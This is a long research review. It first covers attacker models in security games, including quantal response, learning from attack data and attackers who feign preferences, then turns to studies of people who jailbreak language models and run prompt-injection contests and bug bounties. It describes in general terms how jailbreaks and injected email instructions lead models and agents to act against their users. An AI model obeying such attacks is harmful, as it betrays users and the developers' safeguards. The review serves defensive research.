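In the 16-machine game with version 3 scores, the equilibrium defence should have had a payoff of −76.92 under the standard theory. Its payoff was between −77.41 and −77.45, because five machines tied and the attacker split attacks among them. The quantal defence protected the same five machines in slightly different proportions, and its payoff was 0.03 to 0.49 points higher than the equilibrium defence's, averaging 0.19 higher.

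The tie hurt the defender much more with version 2 scores. Nine machines tied, and the defender's payoff from an attack on one of them ranged from −63.1 to −91.7. Under the standard theory, the defender would get −63.1, but the equilibrium defence got about −80. With λ at 2, the quantal defence got −65.5.

Rahman and colleagues also tested a defence planned for λ = 2 on attackers who don't follow the logit rule. Across all 18 attackers tested, some of them quantal, it did better than the equilibrium defence against 12, tied with it against two and did worse against four. It gained 0.19 points when the attacker's errors were normally distributed, and as much as 1.08 when the attacker chose whichever nearly best target hurt the defender most.

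The four losses were between 0.12 and 0.24 points. Three came against attackers who usually play one exact best response and otherwise pick at random, and the fourth came against an attacker who plays a best response to a defender who places decoys at random. When targets are tied, these attackers concentrate on one instead of dividing their attacks among them. That helps the equilibrium defence if they choose the target the standard theory assumes, so the size of these losses depends on how the simulation breaks ties.

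### Is the gain 0.25 percent or 175 percent?

The study's summary lists gains of 46 to 175 percent, but an average gain of 0.19 points on a payoff near −77 is only 0.25 percent. Even in the version 2 game, the gain at λ = 2 is about 18 percent.

The larger percentages come from a separate test, in which Rahman and colleagues rebuilt the 16-machine game with 25 parameter settings and averaged the results over four values of λ. They normalized the payoffs separately for each setting. The percentages are not comparable with those from the main games, even though the 25 settings include the one used there. Even a 46 percent improvement on −77 would raise the defender's payoff to about −42.

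Multiplying all payoffs by a constant wouldn't change a percentage gain. The normalization must therefore have moved the zero point or altered the game in some other way, and the published figures don't show which. The absolute gains are a better guide to the size of the effect. Rahman and colleagues call the margins modest and emphasize how consistent they are.

The payoff scale also limits what the 144 wins show about human error. The attacker's payoffs run from roughly −40 to 110, a range more than seven times as wide as in the guards-and-treasure game. The lowest λ in the comparison, 0.5, therefore corresponds to almost 4 in that game, where crowd workers' λ was below 1. Attackers this accurate rarely attack anything but the tied targets. The study, which had no human players, mostly measures how much the defender loses from ties, not from the occasional attacks on neglected targets that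 did so much damage in the human experiments.

Within these limits, the quantal defence protects against a wrong attacker model for a small loss in expected payoff. Across the four games, Rahman and colleagues put its expected payoff at λ = 2 between 0.4 and 2.4 points below the payoff that the standard theory predicts for the equilibrium defence. A defender who doesn't want to choose a single λ can maximize the average payoff over all six values, which improved the average result by another 0.03 points.

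### How much data a model needs

A defender can reduce the risk of a wrong model by learning from past attacks. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* calculates how many attacks are enough for a version of SUQR in which every target has its own constant appeal. With T targets, an allowed prediction error of α and a chance δ of exceeding it, the number grows in proportion to

(1/α²) × [log(1/δ) + T log(T/α)].

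Doubling the number of targets a little more than doubles the second term, and halving the allowed error roughly quadruples the total data required. Ordinary SUQR, which uses the same few weights for every target, needs even less data because log(T/α) replaces T log(T/α).

The paper also considers a far more flexible model, which assumes only that a small change in coverage can't cause a sudden jump in behaviour. The corresponding term is T^(T+1)/α^T, or 100 billion for ten targets even at α = 1. But these are worst-case guarantees, and a flexible model can do well with much less data. On 655 recorded attacks in a Ugandan park divided into 2,423 cells, the flexible model predicted attacks better than either version of SUQR. SUQR did better on Mechanical Turk data, which had about 40 attacks for each of 16 coverages.

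Accurate predictions of the attacker's behaviour guarantee a good defence only if the data include some coverages close to the truly best one and some close to the one the model recommends.

Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, avoid this condition by relying on the form of the logit rule. They assume a target's appeal is a linear function of its coverage x, wx + c, with a separate w and c for each target. The logarithm of the ratio between attacks on two targets then equals the difference in their appeal. With n targets, each assignment of coverage across the targets gives n − 1 equations.

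The model has 2n unknown numbers, but the defender needs only 2n − 1 because adding the same constant to every target's appeal does not change the attacker's behaviour. Two coverages give 2n − 2 equations, which is one too few. Three coverages are enough, even if none is a good defence, provided they differ sufficiently at every target and avoid certain special relationships.

In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, observing about 2,000 attacks under each defender coverage kept the largest error in any target's predicted share of attacks to around two percentage points. Haghtalab and colleagues consider this amount of data realistic for wildlife protection, because rangers in some areas find more than 1,000 snares a year. But at 1,000 a year, finding the 6,000 snares needed for three coverages would take six years, and the poachers' preferences would have to stay the same throughout.

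The choice of coverages also mattered when the data came from real people. Haghtalab and colleagues fitted the model to the three most different coverages and then to the three most similar. The fit to the most different coverages predicted better in 19 of 22 payoff structures from one experiment and in 7 of 8 from another.

The method extrapolates to untried coverages, so it depends heavily on the straight-line assumption. Players in the poaching game responded to coverage along an S-shaped curve, which a straight line would misrepresent. Haghtalab and colleagues extend their result to polynomial curves, but a polynomial of degree d requires 2d + 1 coverages. Some of these must protect certain targets with exactly the same probability, a requirement that old patrol records are unlikely to meet.

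### Why noisy attackers are easier to learn

Errors can make an attacker's preferences easier to discover. A perfectly rational attacker reveals only which target is best. At the equilibrium coverage in the example, such an attacker never chooses C, so the defender can't tell how much worse C is than A. A quantal attacker with λ = 0.76 chooses A 39 percent of the time and C 21 percent. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio 39/21 by λ gives the true difference between the two targets, 0.8 points.

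*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea from security games to any game in which one player commits first. If the leader has m actions and can see the follower's exact choice probabilities, m suitably different commitments are enough to recover everything about the follower's payoffs that affects behaviour, however many actions the follower has. If the follower is perfectly rational, the number of observations needed grows exponentially with the size of the game in the worst case.

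A leader normally sees single choices rather than probabilities. Wu and colleagues show that the required number of observations is then proportional to

m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²),

where n is the number of follower actions, ε is the allowed error (in payoffs multiplied by λ) and ρ is the probability of the rarest choice. As the follower becomes more accurate, ρ shrinks and informative mistakes become scarce. Too much noise is also a problem, because nearly random choices reveal little about payoffs. In their simulated games, learning was slower when λ was very low and became unreliable when it was very high.

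In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower gains 1 from one action and 0.9 from another, whatever the leader does. The leader chooses between two options, A and B. If the follower takes the first action, the leader gains 1.1 with A and 0.9 with B. If the follower takes the second, the leader loses 99 with A and gains 100 with B. A perfectly rational follower always takes the first action, so a leader who expects one should choose A. But at λ = 7.6, a value that Wu and colleagues cite from human experiments with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the follower takes the second action 32 percent of the time. The leader then loses about 31 points on average with A and gains about 32 with B.

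### Training for the defender's payoff

Two equally inaccurate attacker models can lead to very different losses for the defender. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* proves this for a game with two targets, one guard and a perfectly rational attacker who gets nothing if caught. Suppose the targets are worth 0.7 and 0.3 to the attacker, and the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either. The defender's best strategy under its model is to cover each target with a probability equal to that target's estimated value.

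| Estimated values, and coverage | Target attacked | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | First | 40% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Second | 80% |

Both estimates are off by 0.1, but one causes the defender twice as much loss as the other. The correct estimate creates a tie, with the attack succeeding 30 percent of the time at the first target and 70 percent at the second.

This is why the paper trains its neural network directly on the defender's payoff. For each training game, the network predicts the attacks, and a solver finds the best coverage against them. A formula based on SUQR then estimates the payoff that coverage would have produced. The training procedure calculates how a small change in the prediction would change the coverage, and therefore the payoff, and adjusts the network to raise the payoff. To make this possible, it replaces the coverage optimization problem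 with a simpler quadratic one near the solution.

This method improved the defender's estimated payoff on choices by human players by up to 33 percent with 8 targets and 66 percent with 24, compared with a network trained for accuracy. These are the best results across different amounts of training data. The advantage was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with 8. In simulations it shrank as the data grew, because the method works by making prediction errors less harmful to the defender, and more data left fewer errors.

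*Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) uses no explicit attacker model. Its neural network predicts the defender's payoff directly from a coverage. An evolutionary algorithm then combines and modifies coverages, keeping those with high predicted payoffs.

The algorithm was tested on 90 simulated games about inspecting network traffic, with attackers who followed anchoring, quantal response or prospect theory. In every group of games, it did at least as well as an exact solution that assumed perfect rationality, and it came close to a version that was given the attacker's true model. In one-step games with 128 targets and a prospect-theory attacker, the average payoffs were −0.347 for the algorithm, −0.462 for the exact solution and −0.345 for the version given the true model. With four targets, the differences were negligible.

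This shows that a defender can learn a good response without specifying the attacker's bias, but the training data were unrealistic. For each game, the network was trained on 5,000 randomly generated coverages, each paired with the exact payoff it would produce. A security agency has tried far fewer coverages and sees only individual attacks.

### Attackers who feign a pattern

Every method of learning from attacks assumes that the attacks show what the attacker wants. An attacker who knows that the defender is learning may attack differently to mislead the defender. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) models an attacker who consistently imitates one with different payoffs, so that the defender plans for the wrong payoffs. *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* studies the same tactic in security games.

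In the three-target example, suppose the attacker behaves as if the reward at C were 9 instead of 1. A defender who believes the false reward and assumes the attacker is perfectly rational changes the coverage from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to about (0.45, 0.17, 0.38). The attacker then strikes A and gets 3.6 points instead of 1.8, while the defender's payoff there falls from 1 to −0.53. The attack doesn't expose the deception, because A is also a best response under the false payoffs. The attacker's main disadvantage is that it may have to make a few poor attacks on C to keep up the pretence while the defender is learning.

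The most profitable false payoffs are hard to find because there are infinitely many to choose from. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show that the follower can always compute optimal or near-optimal ones for several ways in which the leader might learn.

If the defender uses a quantal model, the attacker can also fake λ. An attacker who strikes at random for a while looks like one with λ = 0. In the example, the best coverage against random attacks keeps the guard permanently at C, where protection is worth most to the defender. The attacker can then earn 9 points by striking the unguarded A. Against the equilibrium coverage, a random attack earns about 0.27 points less than a best response, so one such strike on A makes up for 27 random attacks. Nguyen and Yadav (2022), in *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal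 Response*, analyse an attacker who imitates a false λ without knowing exactly what value the defender will estimate. This attacker chooses the imitation with the best worst-case result.

Deception becomes more complicated when the defender keeps relearning, because each attack affects both the attacker's current payoff and the defender's later coverage. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) study deception over a fixed number of rounds in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*. In *The Art of Manipulation*, Nguyen and Sinha (2022) have the attacker plan a whole sequence of misleading attacks. In their experiments, also described in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, these attacks significantly benefited the attacker and caused the defender a significant loss.

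The defender can counter deception in several ways. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) uses the logit formula for the defender's own policy. Deception helps the attacker most when the attacker knows exactly which response the defender's strategy will induce. The logit policy makes that response random but favours responses that are better for the defender, which limits the harm from the added uncertainty. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, instead have the defender account for possible imitation, which greatly reduces the loss.

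A defender can also rely less on information that an attacker might falsify. Maximin needs no information about the attacker, but it gets only −2.38 in the example. MATCH doesn't use λ, so an attacker can affect it by faking payoffs but not by faking λ. In Rahman and colleagues' networks, the defence hardly depended on the assumed λ, so an attacker who faked a λ within the range they tested would have achieved little.

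The objection also assumes much of the rationality that the behavioural models dropped. An attacker who often fails to pick the best of eight gates is unlikely to work out the best false λ. A simple feint doesn't require an optimal plan, though. The research on deception uses computed attackers, so it shows what deception could achieve rather than how often people attempt it. The incentive to deceive is strongest for a single organized group that attacks often enough to benefit from the defender's mistake. Among many independent attackers, one who wastes an attack on a feint takes the whole loss and shares the benefit with everyone else.

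## What is known about people who jailbreak language models

Someone who fails to jailbreak a language model has usually lost only a few minutes and can try again straight away, whereas a poacher who picks the wrong place can lose a day's work or go to prison. People also try to jailbreak models for very different reasons. Hobbyists enjoy the challenge, prize-seekers compete for money, and others want the harmful output itself. Researchers know a fair amount about hobbyists and prize-seekers but very little about the people who want the harmful output.

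### The first year of sharing

The early evidence comes from public posts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts.

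Of these accounts, 632 (79 percent) shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Those 28 averaged nine prompts each, so fewer than 4 percent of the accounts supplied roughly 18 percent of the prompts. The most active account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly moved on to newer models as they came out.

These figures describe how people share jailbreaks, not how they attack models. An account with a single post may belong to someone who tried hundreds of jailbreaks in private, and one person may have several accounts. Shen and colleagues also found their Discord servers through a public directory, so they missed groups that don't advertise.

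People often built on each other's prompts. Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters by similarity of wording. They call these clusters "communities", but each is a group of texts, not people. About 91 percent of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and these smaller clusters averaged only two accounts and 42 days of sharing. The larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users spread and adapt a prompt once it has proved effective. That is plausible, but a cluster with more prompts will tend to involve more accounts and last longer whatever made it grow.

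Jailbreaks moved slowly between platforms. They typically reached websites 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord, and one cluster took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Some of this delay seems deliberate, because people on Discord asked others to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. The slow spread is therefore weak evidence that people were slow to notice which jailbreaks worked.

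One website, FlowGPT, required people to say which model a prompt was for. About 90 percent of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and fewer than 3 percent for GPT-4. The free version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 at the time, so people may have targeted it because they had access to it rather than because they thought it was the easiest to jailbreak.

Another site, JailbreakChat, let users vote on whether a jailbreak worked and listed the most popular ones first. A visitor could reuse a listed prompt for almost any request. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used the site's votes and Shen and colleagues' collection to study how jailbreaks changed between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions was enough to keep up, which suggests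 that general-purpose jailbreaks changed gradually.

However, the method partly produces this result. Nobody had records of how often people used each jailbreak, so Piet and colleagues simulated daily use by drawing prompts in proportion to their votes. Votes accumulate, so old prompts with many votes stay common in the simulated data even if people have stopped using them.

All of this describes chatbots and habits from three years ago, and newer work has focused on the prompts rather than the people. For example, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 jailbreaks and similar attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models (*PrompTrend*, 2025). *Blind Compliance* (2026), a study of one jailbreak whose creator publicly takes credit for it, still describes jailbreaks as widely shared in these communities but little studied outside them.

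### Curiosity, fun and reputation

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 to find out why people jailbreak language models. They started with those most active in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included research scientists, software engineers, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

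Most of the jailbreakers attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it or were curious about what would happen. One asked, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses. Others did it because they already tested models for a living or hoped to be hired to do so. Many mentioned social recognition, and one had written a post that about 100,000 people saw.

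These motives affect which goals people choose. Several interviewees treated jailbreaking as a game and picked a forbidden topic because it was absurd or difficult, even though they had no use for the answer. Such a person may value a hard target more than an easy one and can value a funny failure more than a success.

Most of them spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. They borrowed ideas freely and were careful to give credit. Most kept no organized record of what they tried or how the model responded, although many thought they should. They relied largely on memory and scattered notes while the models kept changing.

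Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but their sample was very unlikely to reveal malicious activity. They recruited people who openly published their attacks, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. Nearly all the participants were men. The researchers approached twelve women and other non-male practitioners, but only four agreed to an interview.

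*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of about 900 chatbot users, 28 percent of whom had jailbroken a chatbot on purpose. Between 13 and 14 percent of the whole sample gave each of three motives: entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and getting specific information that it had refused to provide. These shares add up to more than 28 percent, so many people must have had more than one motive.

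Nearly half of the jailbreakers wanted a refused answer at least some of the time, a much more practical motive than most of Inie and colleagues' interviewees described. They didn't necessarily want to do harm, because chatbots also refuse harmless requests, and people may call very mild attempts "jailbreaks". The jailbreakers were somewhat younger than other users and rated their own knowledge of chatbots more highly. Women made up 26 percent of the jailbreakers, compared with 42 percent of the whole sample.

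### Beginners and self-rated experts

Interviews and surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead recorded 92 people as they tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Participants had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers called the 46 people with scores of 5 or less novices and the other 46 experts. Everyone had unlimited attempts, could stop at any time and received a $15 gift card.

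| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a plain request | 39 of 46 (85%) | 11 of 46 (24%) |
| Result of the plain request | Always failed | Always failed |
| Typical later attempts | More varied | Mostly modelled on known jailbreaks |

A plain request may have been a reasonable first move for the novices. It takes seconds, and someone who doesn't know what the model will refuse learns something from the answer. The experts presumably knew already. After the refusal, 21 of the novices made only small changes to the request, and those attempts failed too.

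Experts were more likely to get a detailed story and to succeed repeatedly, while some novices never succeeded. But the experts were less original. Yu and colleagues report that 41 of them imitated known jailbreaks, often reusing the same keywords. (They give this as 95.3 percent, which doesn't match a group of 46.) Novices came up with a wider range of ideas, including an approach missing from the researchers' collection of 448 online jailbreaks. Everyone who tried it succeeded at least once.

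Yu and colleagues suggest that novices wrote more varied prompts because they had seen fewer examples. If so, experience helps people succeed but also narrows what they try. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since the researchers judged variety by reading the prompts and the participants assessed their own expertise. Almost two thirds of the participants were between 18 and 25, and all of them worked on one request that someone else had chosen. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which made no significant difference to their best result.

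### Hundreds of attempts per person

Public competitions provide far more, and more recent, data about people who attack models for prizes. Most attacks in these contests are indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. This is closely related to jailbreaking a chatbot, but the attacker wants an action rather than an answer.

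*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams attacked a simulated email assistant in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest in March and April 2025 on Gray Swan Arena, a website for such competitions. That contest covered 22 models and 44 scenarios, and also allowed direct attacks in chat. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week contest on the same site with 13 models and 41 scenarios, in which an attack counted only if it succeeded and the agent gave the user no sign of it.

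| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Average per participant | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | 839 | 461,640 | 550 | About 3,000 in the first phase |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | 900 | Over 62,000 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 8,648 |

Individuals differ greatly from the average. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the 50 most active participants made about 88 percent of the attempts. They made roughly 4,800 attempts each on average, compared with about 80 for the other 414 participants.

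Successes were just as concentrated, with the top 50 again accounting for about 88 percent of them. If these were largely the same people, they succeeded no more often per attempt than everyone else and had more successes because they made more attempts. They may still have been more skilled, since they could have spent more of their time on difficult models. But the figures don't support the idea that a few experts succeed quickly while everyone else fails.

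Attackers also showed little sign of improving over time. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, although for several models they came faster for a period, perhaps because someone had found a working method and reused it. Some people could have improved without raising the overall success rate if they then moved on to harder tasks.

Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, a quarter of their attempts, and 87 percent of these failed. Either they were poor judges of their own success or they submitted doubtful attacks hoping some would pass. Chance also affected the results, because a successful attack did not always work when the organizers reran it on the same model.

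LLMail-Inject gives the clearest measure of persistence. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many submissions each successful team made before first solving a task. The average was 89 when a text filter protected the assistant, 159 when the defence monitored the model's internal activity, and 506 when a second language model checked the emails for attacks. The standard deviation was much larger than the average in each case, so a few teams must have made far more submissions than the rest.

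These averages leave out teams that never succeeded. In one of the hardest settings, 60 percent of the teams that tried eventually beat the text filter, but only 17 percent beat all the defences combined. Some of the rest may have given up, and some may have seen a better chance of winning points elsewhere. Teams lost only time when they failed, and after each submission they learned which steps of the attack had worked. An attacker who risked losing an account might well stop sooner.

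### Copying and choosing targets

In the contests, people seem to have reused their own ideas more than other people's. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three different scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Three other groups also came from one person each, and nine people wrote the 19 attacks in the fifth. In the early forums, by contrast, dozens of accounts might share versions of the same prompt. People competing for money have a good reason to keep a successful method to themselves.

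The 461,640 submissions to LLMail-Inject contained 208,095 different prompts, so more than half were exact repeats. Many of the repeats probably came from teams reusing their own work, since Abdelnabi and colleagues note that teams often concentrated on one task and then applied a successful method to others. In the second phase, the organizers blocked close variants of earlier attacks and strengthened the other defences. Nobody then beat the full set of defences on the stronger of the two models. Because these changes were made together, it's impossible to tell how much blocking the variants contributed.

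The contests provide less evidence about how attackers choose between models. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the organizers hid the models' names and listed the models in a different order for each participant, so nobody could start with a model known to be weak. Most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, so the average participant tried only about four of the thirteen.

People could still discover which models were easier as they went along. Attempts succeeded 8.5 percent of the time on the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.5 percent of the time on the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini received only about 1.6 times as many attempts (19,600 against 12,000), which looks like a weak response to a 17-fold difference in the chance of success. But this may not be a mistake, because a participant who had already broken a weak model in every scenario could have had more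 to gain from attacking a strong one.

Prize rules shape participants' choices. The 2025 contest on Gray Swan Arena had $171,800 in prizes and rewarded the number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model. LLMail-Inject gave more points for harder tasks and earlier solutions. A participant who keeps attacking a difficult target may be responding to the scoring system, so a researcher inferring preferences from these data has to include the prizes in the payoffs.

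### Bug bounties for universal jailbreaks

AI companies also pay people to attack their defences. The most detailed published results concern Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

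Anthropic was particularly interested in universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden questions. In its first test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants tried to get detailed answers to all ten questions on a list. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, an average of at least 16 hours each. VentureBeat reported in *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* that they could earn up to $15,000, but none of them succeeded.

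In Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge in February 2025, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over eight days, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The challenge had eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. Four teams passed all eight and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that HackerOne calls borderline-universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

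The first test used a prototype and the second was open to the public, so the difference doesn't show that jailbreakers had become more skilled. But together the results show that complete success can be rare even when hundreds of motivated people are trying. A defender still can't ignore the rare cases, because one team that finds a universal jailbreak can pass it on to people who could never have found it themselves.

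*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later Anthropic programme that raised the reward to up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks. Payments like these attract people willing to work for a long time with a small chance of winning. Bounties also set the goal in advance, so their results can't show which forbidden questions people would choose to ask on their own.

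### People who want the harmful output

Researchers have the least data on the jailbreakers who matter most to defenders. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studies online discussions about making sexual images of real people without their consent. In a 4chan thread devoted to this purpose, users prominently discussed jailbroken general-purpose models and modified models that anyone can download. On Reddit, most people sharing resources were promoting commercial services. The Reddit analysis deliberately covered only those services, so it can't show how common jailbreaking is there.

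For these users, a jailbreak is one of several ways to get what they want. If a company makes its model harder to jailbreak, they can download another model or pay for a service, much as an attacker in a security game can move to a less protected target. Such alternatives already existed in 2023, when Shen and colleagues found that Dolly, an openly available model, answered 86 percent of their forbidden questions without a jailbreak. Hobbyists and prize-seekers have less reason to switch, because a model that refuses nothing offers them no challenge or prize.

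The 4chan thread is still public, and it concerns one type of harm. Someone seeking help with fraud or a weapon may behave differently and has a strong reason to stay hidden. They could copy a working jailbreak from a website, use it once and never post anything, so the forum studies, interviews and contests would all miss them. The survey of chatbot users might have counted them, but only if they admitted what they had done.

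## Do these models describe jailbreak communities better than perfect rationality?

No published study appears to have fitted quantal response, SUQR or prospect theory to the choices of people who jailbreak language models. *To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025) uses quantal response in a jailbreaking experiment, but to describe how the attacked model answers. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fits a logistic model to human red-teamers' records, but that model predicts which attempts succeed, not which ones people choose to make. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose security games as a tool for AI safety and write that learning attacker models from jailbreak logs is still difficult.

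Without such a study, the answer depends on whether jailbreaking resembles the games in which behavioural models beat perfect rationality.

### Jailbreaking as a security game

| In a security game | At an airport | In jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A terminal | A forbidden request, put in a certain way to a certain model |
| Coverage | The chance that a guard is there | The chance that the safeguards stop the attempt |
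| Attacker's reward | Damage and publicity | The output, a prize, reputation or fun |
| Attacker's penalty | Prison or death | Usually a few lost minutes, sometimes an account |
| What the attacker can observe | The guards' habits | The model's response to each attempt |
| Number of attacks | One | Often hundreds |

The closest published match is the game in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each target in the game pairs what the attacker wants (the intent) with a way of disguising it, such as a metaphor or a role-play. The defender divides a fixed budget of effort among these pairs, and the defence catches each pair with some probability. The attacker plays a best response by choosing the disguise that the defence catches least often.

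Suppose the attacker has one intent and ten possible disguises, and the defender has the budget to fully block five. If blocking one disguise gives no protection against the others, the defender's best strategy is to block each one half the time, so the attacker succeeds half the time. If the attacker can combine two disguises, the defender must cover 45 combinations with the same budget, and the attacker's success rate rises to 89 percent. The game also allows for defences that carry over from one disguise to another, which would lower that figure.

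An airport randomizes its guard coverage each day, so an attacker who finds a terminal unguarded on Monday learns little about Tuesday. But a gap in a model's safeguards stays open until someone closes it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their prompt-injection contest against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

Whether it is safe to assume perfect rationality also depends on the payoffs. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, give the attacker 1 and the defender −1 for a jailbreak, and both get 0 otherwise. That makes the game zero-sum, so planning for a perfectly rational attacker is safe. Real interests are less directly opposed. A hobbyist may want an absurd answer that hardly matters to the developer, and may have little interest in the weapons question that worries the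 developer most. That question is like target C in the three-target example, which is unattractive to most attackers but very harmful to the defender if attacked.

With no penalty for failure, coverage is also a poor deterrent. If a success is worth $100 and an attempt costs ten cents' worth of time, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 1,000. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies deterrence directly. The defender first pays to find and repair weaknesses, and the attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching. The paper works out the cheapest combination of finding and repairing that makes searching unprofitable for the attacker. In this model too, the attacker responds optimally.

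### Failed attempts and mistakes

Behavioural models assume that individuals make mistakes. Jailbreakers often fail, but this does not show that they make mistakes, because a perfectly rational attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt also fails about 99 times out of 100. A choice is a mistake only if the attacker had a better option and could have known it was better.

There is some evidence of real mistakes. Many novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment kept making small changes to a request that the model had already refused. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 models and found that the best one for a given model and type of request was often not the obvious choice, so someone who relies on a jailbreak's reputation will often miss the best one.

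Quantal response also assumes that people are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more. This is harder to apply to jailbreaking, because an attempt that seems unlikely to succeed can be worth making for the information it provides. Suppose an attacker has tried method A 20 times with two successes, and method B once without success. The observed success rates are 10 percent for A and zero for B. But if the attacker initially considered all success rates from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, the updated estimates are 14 percent for A and 33 percent for B. Trying B again is the rational choice, though a researcher who looked only at past success rates would count it as an error.

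Attackers can also try many times and keep only their best result. Yu and colleagues therefore scored each participant both by their best attempt and by the sum of all their attempts. The two measures can favour different methods. For example, one method might always produce an answer worth 3 points, while another produces an answer worth 10 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. On a single attempt, the first method is better, averaging 3 points to the second's 1. Over ten attempts, the best answer from the first is still worth 3 points, but the best from the second is worth 6.5 on average. Under a logit rule applied to each attempt separately, choosing the second method would count as a serious mistake.

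Fitting a λ to jailbreaking data is easy, but some λ will fit any single ratio of attempts. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, for example, a λ of about 6 reproduces the 1.6-to-1 ratio of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 if every success is worth one point. This estimate also assumes that participants knew their odds of success, which they had to discover during the contest.

### Searching without a list

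A player in the guards-and-treasure game sees a list of options with the odds for each, but a jailbreaker has no such list and learns the odds only by trying. Even after 100 failures in a row, a jailbreaker can be only fairly confident that the chance of success is below 3 percent.

The logit rule gives every option some probability, but a technique nobody has thought of has no chance of being used, however well it would work. The rule also needs the whole list of options to calculate any of the probabilities. This is a serious problem for modeling jailbreak communities because the list is hard to define. Any prompt has countless paraphrases, and counting each as a separate option would distort the predictions.

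Han and Zhu run into the same difficulty, though they start with an attacker who in theory plays a best response. Nobody can list every possible prompt, so in practice they simulate a search. The simulated attacker tries variations on prompts that the model did not refuse and abandons the ones it refused. This is closer to SHARP, in which earlier successes and failures change an attacker's next choice, than to a one-time choice among known options.

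The defender is searching as well. Majumdar and Chavan prove that repeated testing will eventually close every gap in a finite list of attacks, provided that each open gap has at least some fixed chance of being found in every round, that repairs work and that later updates do not undo them. With N attacks and a chance ε of finding each one per round, the defender can be sure of full protection with probability 1 − δ after

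log(N/δ) / ε

rounds. For 10,000 attacks, a 1 percent chance per round and 95 percent certainty, that is about 1,220 rounds. If the list keeps growing, as it does when models accept longer inputs, every particular attack still gets repaired in the end, but there may always be some other attack that works.

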